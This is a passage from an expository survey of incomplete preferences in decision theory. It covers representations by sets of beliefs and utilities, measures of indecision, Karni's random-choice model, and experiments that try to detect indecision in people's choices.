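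This axiom is harder to grasp than Riella's, but Nau uses an example with three states to show that it can tighten the lower bound on an act's expected utility. The usual axiom allows the expected utility to be as low as 0.5, although no pair that fits the person's stated preferences puts it below about 0.564. Applying the stronger axiom once raises the bound to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly raises it to about 0.564.

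The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld suggested obtaining the missing preferences by indirect reasoning. In the three-state example, the person would contradict the axioms if she preferred a 54 percent chance of the best prize to the act, so by Seidenfeld's principle she must prefer the act. Nau replies that for someone who may leave options unranked, ruling out one preference does not establish the opposite one. She might take the 54 percent chance without preferring it. Nau accepts that the principle may still be worth adopting, but as a further axiom about rational preference, which needs its own defence. That seems right, because the inference assumes the completeness that the theory drops.

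### Why two people may have no compromise

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used sets of pairs in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), a decade before Nau. They wanted a foundation for robust Bayesian statistics, in which statisticians look for conclusions that hold under a range of initial beliefs.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also start from strict preference, which they assume is transitive and satisfies independence. They reject the usual Archimedean axiom as too strong. It requires that if a person prefers $100 to an umbrella and the umbrella to nothing, she also prefers the umbrella to some small enough chance of $100. A person who knows only that the umbrella is worth more than nothing and less than $100 may not be able to name such a chance. They replace the axiom with a condition on converging sequences, which such a person can satisfy.

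Their work rests on a surprising result they proved in 1989. If two people differ in both beliefs and utilities but rank at least two prizes the same way, then no pair (π, u) of beliefs and utilities other than their own two respects all the strict preferences they share.

If they differed only in their beliefs, compromise would be easy. A third person who put the chance of rain at 0.5 would respect everything on which people with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 agree. The same is true of an average utility for people who differ only in their tastes. But consider again the first committee, whose cautious member puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and whose risk-neutral member puts it at 0.6. Offer them two acts:

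- f gives a 44 percent chance of $100 if it rains, and $35 if it does not.
- g gives $35 if it rains, and a 45 percent chance of $100 if it does not.

The cautious member's expected utility is 0.531 for f and 0.507 for g (with the utility of $100 set at 1). The risk-neutral member's is 0.404 for f and 0.390 for g. Both prefer f. An arbitrator who puts the chance of rain at 0.5, however, prefers g whatever utility function he uses, because the $35 is equally likely under both acts, while the chance of $100 is 44 percent under f and 45 percent under g.

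The reason is that the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Averaging the two members' evaluations makes $35 worth about 0.447 if it rains and 0.495 if it does not. This average is consistent with all their shared preferences, but nobody whose utility for money is the same in both cases has such an evaluation. Sets of pairs are therefore usually not convex and may consist of separate pieces. Proofs that separate a convex set from a point with a plane, like that of Dubra and colleagues, do not apply to them directly.

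Nau and Riella get round this by working with the larger convex set of functions v(s, x) and then showing that its corners are pairs. Seidenfeld and colleagues build the representation step by step. At each stage, they take an act that the person has not yet fully evaluated and assign it a utility from the range that her preferences leave open. They continue until the preference is complete, and different choices along the way yield the different members of the representing set. (With infinitely many prizes, this requires a transfinite induction, a form of step-by-step argument that continues beyond any finite stage.)

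Their theory starts from strict preference, which oddly allows a person's preferences to satisfy the basic axioms even when no pair of a probability and a utility agrees with all of them. Suppose two pairs represent a person's preferences. One gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and some prize a utility of 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose she then also strictly prefers the prize to a 10 percent chance of the best prize, and a 40 percent chance of the best prize to the prize. The first new preference rules out the first pair, which makes those two options tie, and the second rules out the second pair for the same reason. The averages of the two pairs survive and her preferences still satisfy the basic axioms, but none of these averages is itself a pair.

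Seidenfeld and colleagues accept this and settle for "almost state-independent" utilities, which come as close to state-independence as one likes but may not reach it. In Nau's framework, weak preference is basic, and the person can express the first addition only by naming a chance slightly above 10 percent. State-independence then eliminates one function after another until only the second original pair remains. If she tightens both bounds, her preferences become contradictory.

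The theories that arrive at sets of pairs thus differ mainly in technical respects:

| Theory | Basic relation | Number of prizes | Representing set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seidenfeld and colleagues | Strict preference | Finite or countable | Pairs with almost state-independent utilities |
| Nau | Weak preference | Finite | Pairs and their averages |
| Galaabaatar and Karni | Strict preference | Finite | Pairs |
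| Riella | Weak preference | Finite | Pairs |

The restriction to finitely many prizes is awkward for examples about money, where a prize might be any sum from $0 to $100. Riella removes it for a person with only one belief. He takes any act, treats each lottery it gives as a single prize, and adds the best and worst prizes to the list. The list is finite, so the theorem about pairs applies to it. If the person can also rank every bet between the best and worst prizes against every known chance of winning the best one, then all the pairs must have the same belief, and the act reduces to a lottery. Since this works for every act, the reduction axiom holds, and the single-prior model follows for any compact space of prizes.

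This shortcut is not available when both beliefs and tastes are in doubt, because the pairs that represent preferences over one finite list may not be compatible with those for another. Borie (2023), in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, takes a different approach that allows more freedom in the choice of prizes. It uses Savage's framework, in which acts lead directly to prizes and there are no lotteries with known chances. Karni and Galaabaatar (2012), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, replace the convex analysis of earlier methods with a constructive argument for preferences under both risk and uncertainty.

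### Measuring the two doubts

Karni and Vierø's measure of taste incompleteness, which is $25 for the even-chance ticket, has two counterparts for bets on events. Belief incompleteness is found by comparing the bet with lotteries that pay the same prizes at known chances, and it is the width of the range of chances for which a person cannot rank the lottery against the bet. Overall incompleteness is the width of the range of sure sums that she cannot rank against the bet. For the person who combines every a from 0.5 to 1 with every chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, belief incompleteness is 0.2 and overall incompleteness for the rain ticket is $44.

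Karni and Vierø prove that, for preferences of the product form, belief incompleteness at an event E equals the highest probability of E in Π minus the lowest. It depends neither on the prizes nor on the utility functions. The reason is simple. Compare a bet that pays x if E occurs and y otherwise with a lottery that pays x with known probability r and y otherwise, where x is the larger sum. The difference between their expected utilities is

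(π(E) − r)(u(x) − u(y)).

The observer's first test works because the second factor is positive for every utility function that increases with money, so which option is better depends only on π(E) and r.

Taste incompleteness does depend on the lottery. Karni and Vierø show that, for small risks, it is roughly half the variance of the lottery multiplied by the difference between the person's highest and lowest degrees of risk aversion. They measure risk aversion with the standard Arrow–Pratt measure, −u″/u′, which for x^a is (1 − a)/x. For an even chance of $45 or $55, the formula gives 12.5 cents, almost exactly the true width. For the ticket, which is a large risk, it gives $12.50, half the true width of $25.

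Karni and Vierø write the overall measure as the width of the belief interval times the stakes, plus the highest risk premium at the lowest probability, minus the lowest risk premium at the highest probability. A risk premium is the amount by which a lottery's average payout exceeds the sure sum that is equally good. For the rain ticket, the first part is 0.2 × $100 = $20. At a chance of 0.4, the average payout is $40 and the ticket is worth $16 under the most cautious utility, so the highest premium is $24. At a chance of 0.6, the lowest premium is zero, under the risk-neutral utility. The total is $44, while the separate measures add up to $45 ($20 for beliefs plus $25 for tastes at an even chance). The overall measure is not simply their sum because the two doubts interact: uncertainty about the chance of rain is also uncertainty about which lottery she is valuing.

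The overall measure depends on tastes even when they are settled. With beliefs ranging from 0.4 to 0.6, the measure for the rain ticket is $20 if a person's a is exactly 1, and about $21.13 if it is exactly 0.75.

The influence of tastes disappears when the stakes are very small. Suppose a bet pays $101 if it rains and $100 otherwise. The person with both doubts cannot rank it against sums from about $100.40 to $100.60, a range of about 20 cents on a stake of one dollar. Karni and Vierø prove that, as the two prizes approach each other, the ratio of overall incompleteness to the stakes approaches the width of the belief interval. The prizes must be close together relative to what she receives anyway. If her utilities are x^a, a ticket that pays $1 or nothing does not remove the influence of tastes, because she still cannot rank it against sums from 16 to 60 cents.

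When preferences have the product form, a person who is less decided than another about both beliefs and tastes is also less decided overall. The two committees show that this result depends on the product form. They have the same belief incompleteness and the same taste incompleteness at every lottery, but their overall incompleteness at the rain ticket is $44 for one and $4 for the other. Measuring each doubt separately does not reveal how the two combine, so an observer also has to offer the person a choice that involves both, such as the rain ticket against $45.

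The first test also has a more basic limit, because it reveals a person's beliefs only if $100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that, even when someone can rank everything and satisfies all the standard axioms, infinitely many combinations of a probability measure and a state-dependent utility produce the same preferences. The standard theory picks the one combination in which the utility is the same in every state, a choice they regard as a convention that needs justification. Nau also considers the choice arbitrary and untestable, because a higher utility in a state has exactly the same effect as a higher probability of that state.

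Suppose a person is certain that the chance of rain is 0.5 but unsure how much she will value an extra dollar if it rains. She thinks it may be worth anything from two thirds to one and a half times what it is worth to her in dry weather. She will rank the rain ticket against tickets with known chances exactly as if her tastes were settled and the chance of rain lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

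## How does Karni turn incomparability into choice probabilities?

A theory that requires agreement across a set of utilities or beliefs makes no prediction when those utilities or beliefs conflict. The person with the unsettled a cannot rank the ticket against $26 or against $49, and the theory of Dubra and colleagues treats the two cases alike. Yet one would expect her to choose the ticket over $26 almost every time, and $49 over the ticket almost every time. Karni and Safra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* that an option "almost better" than another should be more likely to be chosen. Karni has since built a model that gives the probabilities.

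### Drawing a utility function at random

In Karni (2021), in *Incomplete risk attitudes and random choice behavior*, a person has a set U of utility functions, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, and also a probability measure μ on that set. When she has to choose between two lotteries she cannot rank, she behaves as if a function came up at random from U with the probabilities in μ. She then takes the lottery with the higher expected utility under that function. The chance that she chooses p over q is therefore

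μ({u in U : E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u)}),

which is the total weight of the utilities that favour p. If every function in U favours p, the chance is 1, so the model agrees with the preferences she already has. Earlier work on random choice by undecided people, as Karni notes, had established only that every undominated option has some chance of being chosen.

Suppose every value of a from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely. The ticket beats a sure $36 when 100 × (½)^(1/a) is above 36, which happens when a is above about 0.678. Those values make up 64 percent of the range, so she chooses the ticket about 64 percent of the time.

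| Sure sum | Chance that she chooses the ticket |
|---|---|
| $26 | 97% |
| $30 | 85% |
| $36 | 64% |
| $40 | 49% |
| $45 | 26% |
| $49 | 6% |

These figures depend only on which option has the higher utility under each function, not on the size of the difference. Rescaling a function therefore doesn't change them, although it did move the switching point of the averaged utility v. The two approaches can also lead to different choices. Someone who maximises v always takes a sure $39.50 over the ticket, but someone who draws a at random takes the ticket slightly more than half the time.

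Karni (2024), in *Irresolute choice behavior*, extends the model to decisions under uncertainty, where the random draw can determine beliefs as well as tastes. If a is 1 and every chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, a person chooses the rain ticket over $45 75 percent of the time. If a instead varies evenly from 0.5 to 1, independently of the chance of rain, she chooses the rain ticket over $36 about 63 percent of the time.

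### Waiting for a decoy

Karni's explanation for this way of choosing, which he first gave in an unpublished manuscript, is that an undecided person puts off the choice until a third option, which he calls a mental decoy, comes to mind. She then takes one of the two original options if it is at least as good as the decoy and she cannot rank the other against the decoy. Otherwise she keeps waiting.

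Suppose she is choosing between the ticket and $36. If she happens to think of a sure $30, she takes the $36, because it is better than $30 and she cannot rank the ticket against $30. If she thinks of a ticket with a 45 percent chance of winning, she takes the even-chance ticket, because it is better than the 45 percent ticket and she cannot rank the $36 against the 45 percent ticket. Thinking of $20 or $100 does not help her choose, because both options are better than $20 and worse than $100.

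To get probabilities from this story, we must specify how likely each decoy is to come to mind. Suppose that half of the decoys are sure sums, with every sum from $0 to $100 equally likely, and half are tickets for $100, with every chance of winning equally likely. Decoy sums between $25 and $36 lead her to take the money, and decoy tickets with a chance between 36 and 50 percent lead her to take the ticket. All other decoys leave her waiting. The two ranges are 11 and 14 points wide, so she ends up with the ticket 14 times out of 25, or 56 percent of the time.

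An observer sees the choice but not the decoy that influenced it. Karni therefore uses the functions in U to represent whatever came to the person's mind. He calls U a "canonical signal space", and the person behaves as if she had waited for a signal u and then chosen according to it.

This assumes more than the story does, because a decoy, unlike a utility function, doesn't settle every choice. The thought of $30 decides between the ticket and $36 but not between the ticket and $28. The decoys in the example also don't fit any single set of weights on a. The weights that match her choices between the even-chance ticket and sure sums imply that she would choose a 60 percent ticket over $48 about 52 percent of the time, but with the decoys she chooses it exactly half the time.

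### The preference does not supply the weights

A person's incomplete preferences limit which utility functions can belong to U. A function that ranked the ticket above $51, for example, would sometimes lead her to choose against her strict preference, so it cannot belong to U. But her preferences don't determine the weights on the remaining functions, so μ is new information about her.

With equal weights on all values of a, she chooses the ticket over $36 about 64 percent of the time. She chooses it 41 percent of the time if the weights decline steadily from a = 0.5 and reach zero at a = 1, and 87 percent if they instead rise steadily from zero at a = 0.5. Her incomplete preferences are the same in all three cases. As with Aumann's averages, the result of using equal weights depends on how we label the functions. If we label each function by 1/a, which runs from 1 to 2, and put equal weights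 on all values of 1/a, she chooses the ticket only 47 percent of the time.

Even the list of functions that might come up is not quite settled. Karni and Safra say the incomplete preference determines the list uniquely, citing the uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues, but that theorem determines only the largest representing set ⟨U⟩, which also contains averages such as v. If v came up every time, she would always choose the ticket over $36.

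At the other extreme, μ might assign zero probability to part of U. If it assigned zero probability to values of a above 0.75, she would never choose the ticket over $45, and an observer would conclude that she prefers the $45. Certain choice is a reliable sign of preference only if μ assigns positive probability to every range of values of a.

### States of mind

Karni and Safra derive the probabilities from two further kinds of preference. They assume that a person may be in any of a finite number of states of mind when she chooses. Each state of mind is a complete preference over acts, with its own beliefs and attitude to risk, so it corresponds to one of the pairs in Galaabaatar and Karni's theory. She does not know in advance which one she will be in, but has beliefs about it.

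Economists usually measure beliefs by offering bets. Nobody can settle a bet on a state of mind, however, because only the person herself can observe it. Karni and Safra therefore look at choices between menus, an approach that David Kreps introduced in 1979 and that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini developed in 2001. The person chooses a menu now and picks an option from it later, when she knows her state of mind. Her choice of menu is not random. She values a menu M at

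Σ μ(ω)u(ω, M_ω),

where ω is a state of mind and M_ω is the option she would pick from M in that state.

Suppose she has two equally likely moods, cautious (a = 0.5) and bold (a = 1). With the utility of $100 set at 1, the ticket has a utility of 0.5 in either mood, while $36 has a utility of 0.6 in the cautious mood and 0.36 in the bold one. A menu with only the ticket is worth 0.5 to her, and a menu with only the $36 is worth 0.48. A menu with both is worth 0.55, because she can take the money when she is cautious and the ticket when she is bold.

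Her choices between menus do not reveal how likely she thinks each mood is. Suppose instead that she has an 80 percent chance of being cautious, but that everything matters only a quarter as much to her in that mood. The value of every menu is then 0.4 times what it was, so she makes the same choices between menus. But she now chooses the ticket over $36 only 20 percent of the time instead of 50. The same difficulty arises with the chance of rain and the value of a dollar on a wet day.

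To separate the two explanations, Karni and Safra add what they call introspective preferences. These concern hypothetical lotteries that specify how likely each state of mind is and what she would receive in it. For example, we might ask her how likely the cautious mood would have to be for $36 to be just as good as the ticket. She would answer about 58 percent if money matters equally in both moods, and about 85 percent if it matters only a quarter as much in the cautious mood. Her actual beliefs about her moods do not affect her answer, because the chances in the question are hypothetical.

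A consistency axiom connects the two kinds of preference. Roughly, if two prospects differ only in what she receives in one state of mind, and that state matters to her choice of menu, both kinds of preference must rank them the same way. The utility her menu choices reveal in each state ω is therefore her introspective utility multiplied by a positive number b(ω). Dividing b(ω) by the sum of these numbers over all states gives the probability μ(ω). In the example, her menu choices give the two moods equal importance. If her answer to the hypothetical question is 58 percent, the moods must be equally likely. If it is 85 percent, the cautious mood must be four times as likely as the bold one, to make up for mattering less. The probabilities are unique as long as every state of mind affects some choice between menus.

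This result relies partly on purely verbal evidence, because people cannot normally choose their moods and can only say what they would prefer. Karni and Safra accept that their theory is therefore not one of revealed preference. They defend it by citing Savage, who distrusted questions about how people feel but saw some merit in asking what they would do in a given situation.

They also make the bolder assumption that a person's beliefs about her future moods match how often she actually chooses each option. Someone who feels daring a week before a decision may underestimate how cautious she will be when she has to choose. If the assumption holds, the theory can predict how choices respond to news. For instance, a bad medical report that makes gloomy moods more likely should change her choice probabilities by an amount an economist could calculate beforehand.

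### Random choice without indecision

One can also start with the choice frequencies and work back to the utilities. In 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a person's choices between lotteries to look as if she drew an expected utility function at random. Adding an option to a menu must never make another option more likely to be chosen, and mixing every option with the same lottery must leave the probabilities unchanged. She must choose only options that are not mixtures of others on the menu, and her choice probabilities must vary continuously as one menu is mixed with another. Karni and Safra show that their model satisfies all four conditions when applied to lotteries.

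In the ticket example, an observer who knows that the utilities have the form x^a could recover μ from enough choices. The share of times she chooses the ticket over $36 gives the total weight μ puts on values of a above 0.678, and the share for $40 gives the weight on values above 0.756. Repeating this for every sum from $25 to $50 gives the whole distribution.

Karni's model predicts the 64 percent figure for an undecided person, but observing it would not show that she was undecided. Someone whose tastes change from day to day, but who can rank everything on any given day, could produce the same figure. *Random Choice and Private Information*, a paper by Jay Lu, describes two more possibilities. An investor may decide differently on different occasions because she has received private information about a project, or the data may combine the choices of many people with different information.

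Gul and Pesendorfer's first condition also raises a problem for any model of this type. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people became more likely to choose a product when the menu also included something clearly worse than it, but not clearly worse than its rival. Karni cites their paper, and his mental decoys resemble this effect. But if μ stays the same, adding an option cannot make an existing product more likely to be chosen, because no utility function will favour a product that it did not favour before. Karni could account for the finding only if seeing a real decoy changed μ.

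In a different literature, researchers ask people how confident they are instead of observing how often they choose each option. Minardi and Savochkin (2015), in *Preferences With Grades of Indecisiveness*, start with how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that one act is at least as good as another. As in Bewley's theory, her tastes are settled and she has a set of probability measures. Her confidence equals the weight of the measures under which the first act is at least as good. If a = 1 and the weight is spread evenly over chances of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, she is 75 percent confident that the rain ticket is at least as good as $45. She strictly prefers the ticket exactly when she has full confidence that it is at least as good as the money and no confidence that the money is at least as good as the ticket, so the model refines Bewley's.

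The weights in this model form a capacity. A capacity never gives a set less weight than any part of that set, but unlike probabilities, the weights of separate parts need not add up to the weight of the whole. Minardi and Savochkin (2013) show in *A Note on Preferences With Grades of Indecisiveness Without Reciprocity* that essentially the same representation holds even if her confidence levels in the two directions do not add up to 1. For example, she might be 56 percent confident that the rain ticket is at least as good as $45 and only 6 percent confident of the reverse.

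Karni and Safra show that, for money prizes, their choice probabilities have the properties that Minardi and Savochkin require of confidence. But choice probability and confidence differ, because someone who is 75 percent confident that the ticket is better has a reason to take it every time, not three times out of four. Karni's model is more plausible for a person whose mood changes than for one with a steady doubt.

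### Paying people to predict their own choices

To test the model, an experimenter needs to know a person's μ before observing her choices. Karni proposes a scheme that is meant to give people a financial incentive to reveal it. The scheme uses a fair lottery that pays w + ε or w − ε dollars, such as $55 or $45, and it has four steps:

1. For each amount z from 0 to ε, the subject reports α, the chance that she will choose the lottery over a sure w − z. In practice, the experimenter would ask about a limited number of amounts.
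2. The experimenter draws one of these amounts at random.
3. After a delay of, say, 15 or 30 minutes, the subject chooses between the lottery and the sure sum. She pays a charge of ε(1 − α)² if she takes the lottery and εα² if she takes the sure sum.
4. The experimenter plays the lottery and pays her.

The delay gives a signal time to arrive. The charges follow a rule that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. If the true chance that she will choose the lottery is m, the average charge is

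ε[m(1 − α)² + (1 − m)α²],

which is lowest when α equals m. An honest report therefore seems to be the cheapest.

Karni's theorem covers people who are never risk-seeking. It states that, for small enough ε, the subject's best report is arbitrarily close to the total weight of the utilities that favour the lottery, and is exactly 0 or 1 when all her utilities agree. The stakes have to be small because losing a dollar might otherwise reduce utility more under one utility function than under another. Over a small enough range of money, every smooth utility function is nearly linear, and this difference disappears.

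However, the subject can avoid the charges because, unlike a forecaster predicting rain, she controls the outcome: she decides whether to take the lottery. For the person to whom all values of a from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, an even chance of $55 or $45 is worth between about $49.87 and $50, depending on a, and she is about equally likely to choose it or a sure $49.94. If she honestly reports one half, she pays $1.25 whichever she takes. If she reports 0 instead, she can take the $49.94 and pay nothing. She gives up only the freedom to choose according to her mood, which is worth less than two cents to her on average.

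One half is the worst report she could make, but Karni's proof treats it as the best because small changes to it make no difference to her. Reducing the stakes does not fix this, because the charges shrink in proportion to ε while the disagreement between her utilities shrinks in proportion to ε².

The charges would have to be small compared with that disagreement, which in this example is about 12.5 cents. With a maximum charge of one cent, her best report would be close to the truth. But a report wrong by ten percentage points would then cost her only about a hundredth of a cent on average, so she would have little reason to think carefully about her answer.

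Karni suggests two ways to compare the reports with actual choices. The first is to offer one person the same choice many times and count how often she takes the lottery. This works only if her utility is drawn anew for each choice. Someone who stays cautious all afternoon would choose the same way every time, even if her report was right about her moods in general.

The second way is to offer many people a single choice between the lottery and a sure sum that none of them can rank against it. If 100 people report an average chance of 64 percent of taking the lottery, about 64 of them should take it. This avoids repetition, but the group could pass the test even with wrong individual reports if the errors cancelled out.

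Karni also proposes checking whether the range of sums over which a person is undecided matches the range from Karni and Vierø's elicitation scheme. Repeating the experiment at different levels of w would show how her attitude to risk varies with wealth. If her utilities are x^a, for example, the undecided range for a gain or loss of $5 should shrink from about 12.5 cents at w = $50 to about 1.25 cents at w = $500.

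Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Karni's paper only describes the design, and his publication list on RePEc, an economics database, includes no later study that carries it out. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) ran an experiment with a different incentive scheme, but they designed it to detect choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain, not to measure μ.

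## Can incomplete preferences be seen in what people choose?

When the person with the unsettled a has to choose between the ticket and $36, her choice looks the same as if she had preferred the one she took. Repeating the offer helps only a little, because if she takes the ticket on some days and the money on others, she may be undecided, but she may also be indifferent, careless or changeable. To detect incomplete preferences, an economist needs a pattern of choices that can't be explained in these other ways.

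### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, turned the small-improvement test into a condition on choices. They count a person as indifferent between two options only if everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. If she strictly prefers neither option, but some third option is better or worse than only one of them, she is undecided. The person with the unsettled a is undecided between the ticket and $35, because she prefers $36 to $35 but not to the ticket.

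Suppose an observer knows every option she would be willing to choose from each menu. If the menu has only the ticket and $35, she would take either. If $36 is added, she would take the ticket or the $36, but not the $35. This violates the standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Since she is willing to take $35 when the ticket is available, and is willing to take the ticket from the larger menu, the axiom requires her to be willing to take $35 from that menu too. Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition requires this only if, for each option she would take from the larger menu, she would take $35 from some menu containing that option. She never takes $35 when $36 is available, so the weaker condition does not require her to take it here.

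An observer usually sees one choice at a time, not everything a person would be willing to choose. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, therefore work with repeated choices, and count an option as acceptable if the person chooses it with any positive probability. The three options in one of their examples could be the ticket, $36 and $35. A person choosing between the ticket and either sum takes the ticket half the time. She always takes $36 over $35. From all three, she takes the ticket half the time and $36 half the time. If she randomised only between equally good options, the ticket would be as good as each sum, so the two sums would be equally good, which conflicts with her always taking $36 over $35. The natural explanation is that she cannot rank the ticket against either sum.

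Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a transitive and possibly incomplete preference can explain a person's random choices in this way, with every undominated option having some chance and every other option none, exactly when two conditions hold:

- If she sometimes chooses an option from a menu, she sometimes chooses it from every smaller menu that contains it.
- Take the options that she sometimes chooses from a menu. If she sometimes chooses another option on that menu over each of these in a straight choice between two, she must sometimes choose it from the whole menu.

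The underlying preference is then unique. Indifference alone can explain her choices only if the second condition still holds when "each of these" is replaced by "any one of these", and the example fails this stricter version. The two conditions can also be used to detect someone who knows what she likes but experiments. Suppose a person ranks coffee above tea and tea above cocoa, and one time in ten tries the second-best drink on the menu. She sometimes chooses cocoa when the only other drink is coffee or tea, but never when all three are available, which violates the second condition.

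These conditions depend only on whether a probability is zero, so a single mistake can change the result. If the person in the three-option example ever takes $35 instead of $36 by mistake, every option has a positive chance on every menu, and her choices count as complete indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid accept that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, someone chooses one option over another 99 percent of the time and probably takes the other only by mistake.

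The test also assumes that an undecided person sometimes chooses each undominated option, which need not be true in Karni's random-choice model. Suppose she is also offered a third option, a coin toss that gives her either the ticket or the $36. Unless the value of a that comes up is the single one at which the ticket and the $36 tie, the coin toss is worse than the better of the two. She therefore never chooses it from all three options, but she sometimes chooses it when the only alternative is the ticket, and sometimes when the only alternative is the $36. Her choices fail the second condition even though indecision is their only cause.

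### Changing tastes, error and deliberate randomisation

Besides indecision, random choices can also result from error or from the changing tastes mentioned in the last section. Someone whose a is exactly 0.75 values the ticket at $39.70. If she is most prone to error when two options are close in value, then, like Karni's undecided person, she will nearly always take the ticket over $26 and will take it less reliably over $36.

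A person may also randomise on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, model someone who does so because she prefers a mixture of two options to either one. For example, a person with maxmin expected utility might value the rain ticket and the no-rain ticket at $40 each but an even mixture of them at $50. She takes $45 over either ticket alone, but when both are on the menu she prefers to toss a fair coin between them. Adding the no-rain ticket therefore raises the chance that she takes the rain ticket from zero to one half.

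This violates regularity, the condition in every random-utility model that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the same can happen when all the chances are known. Their person has a set of utility functions and values each lottery at the lowest sure sum that any of them treats as equally good. In their example, she has two functions and these two lotteries:

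| Lottery | Value under first function | Value under second function |
|---|---|---|
| $5 with probability 80%, otherwise nothing | $4 | $2 |
| $12 with probability 20%, otherwise $2 | $2.88 | $4 |

She takes a sure $3 over either lottery alone. When both lotteries are available as well, she takes the first 36 percent of the time and the second 64 percent. This mixture is worth about $3.28 under both functions, so she never takes the $3. (The functions x^a could not produce this behaviour. The lowest value always comes from a = 0.5, so a cautious person would use that function for everything and have nothing to hedge.)

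The cautious person's preferences are complete even though she has two utility functions, so her randomising is not evidence of indecision. A violation of regularity would not prove that someone was hedging either, because the decoy effect that Huber, Payne and Puto reported also violates regularity.

Some evidence favours deliberate randomising over changing tastes as the reason people's choices vary. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite, subjects who were asked the same question three times in a row gave different answers, although they knew it was the same one. Most said afterwards that they had done so on purpose.

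### Letting people put off the choice

One way to look for indecision is to let people avoid choosing. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) offered subjects a lottery and a sum of cash. Subjects could commit to either one immediately and receive a small bonus, or wait a week and then choose without the bonus. Someone who knows which she prefers, and expects to go on preferring it, should commit to it and take the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted waiting as a sign of incomplete preferences. But Halevy and colleagues object that a person may also wait because she expects her tastes to change or likes to keep her options open.

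Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods instead of lotteries. Students at the University of St Andrews saw 26 menus made from five headsets, similar in price but with different features. Some students had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, students made a final choice from a randomly drawn menu they had already seen, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had put off choosing from that menu the first time paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

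About 35 percent of the students who could put off a choice did so at least once. In the first experiment they could try out the headsets before the final choice, so some may have been paying for information. The second experiment offered no new information, yet students put off choices about as often.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also checked whether each student's choices were consistent, meaning that she never chose one headset over another from one menu and did the reverse from another menu. Of the students who had to choose, 57 percent were fully consistent, compared with 71 percent of those who did not have to. Part of this gap arises because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer opportunities to contradict herself. When the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been consistent by luck, the figures were 57 and 61 percent.

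A personality questionnaire gives better evidence. Among students who had to choose from every menu, 70 percent of the most decisive third were consistent, but only 47 percent of the least decisive third were. Both groups made the same number of choices, so luck cannot explain the difference. People may contradict themselves when forced to choose between options they cannot rank, although indecisive people might also be more prone to error. In another experiment, with money lotteries, forcing people to choose made no significant overall difference to consistency.

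Indifference is also common enough to complicate such experiments. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 subjects choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Choosing everything on a menu meant receiving a random item from it, while choosing only some items meant picking one of them later. A standard ranking approximately explained the choices of 100 subjects, and 83 percent of these rankings included at least one tie. But choosing several items counts as indifference in this design, so someone who chose two gift cards because she could not compare them would also appear indifferent.

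### Letting people decline to rank

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly and designed a payment scheme to encourage honest answers. More than 1,300 people took part online, 639 of them in the main version. Participants compared bets on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One bet paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, while another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

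Doubts about tastes or beliefs could make these two bets hard to rank. If the chance of a verb is one third, the second bet pays more on average, $10 against about $9.67, but is much riskier. The second bet is better if a = 1 and the first is better if a = 0.5, so a person unsure which value fits her tastes could not rank them. Even if she knew that her a was exactly 1, she could not rank them if she could say only that the chance of a verb was between 0.3 and 0.4.

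Subjects compared each of these two bets with a list of 25. For every pair, they could rank either bet higher, call the two equal or say they did not know. In a separate part of the experiment, they faced the same pairs but had to pick one bet from each.

As is usual in such experiments, a subject might receive as payment a bet she had picked in the forced choices. For the other part, a computer estimated her preferences from the rankings she had given, ignoring any pair she had declined to rank, and used the estimate to choose a bet for her. She could therefore distort the estimate by giving a false ranking, but not by answering "I don't know".

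In the main sample, 39 percent of subjects declined to rank at least one pair. They did so rarely, however, and only about 3 percent of all comparisons went unranked. Among subjects who declined at all, the average was 3.3 pairs out of 50. (These figures are from the version of October 2022. Halevy and colleagues cite a later one, dated 2024.)

Subjects seem to have understood the difference between indecision and indifference. When the two bets in a pair were identical, 93 percent called them equal and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. Subjects also tended to call bets equal when the payouts were similar, and to decline to choose when they were far apart.

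To separate beliefs from tastes, Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects how likely a verb was and whether they were certain of their answer. Among the uncertain subjects, 43 percent declined to rank at least one pair, compared with 36 percent of the certain ones. One subject was sure that the chance was 40 percent and still declined 14 comparisons. In another version, with about 300 new subjects, the chance was known to be one third or one half, and 37 percent declined at least once. Removing the doubt about beliefs made little difference, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes.

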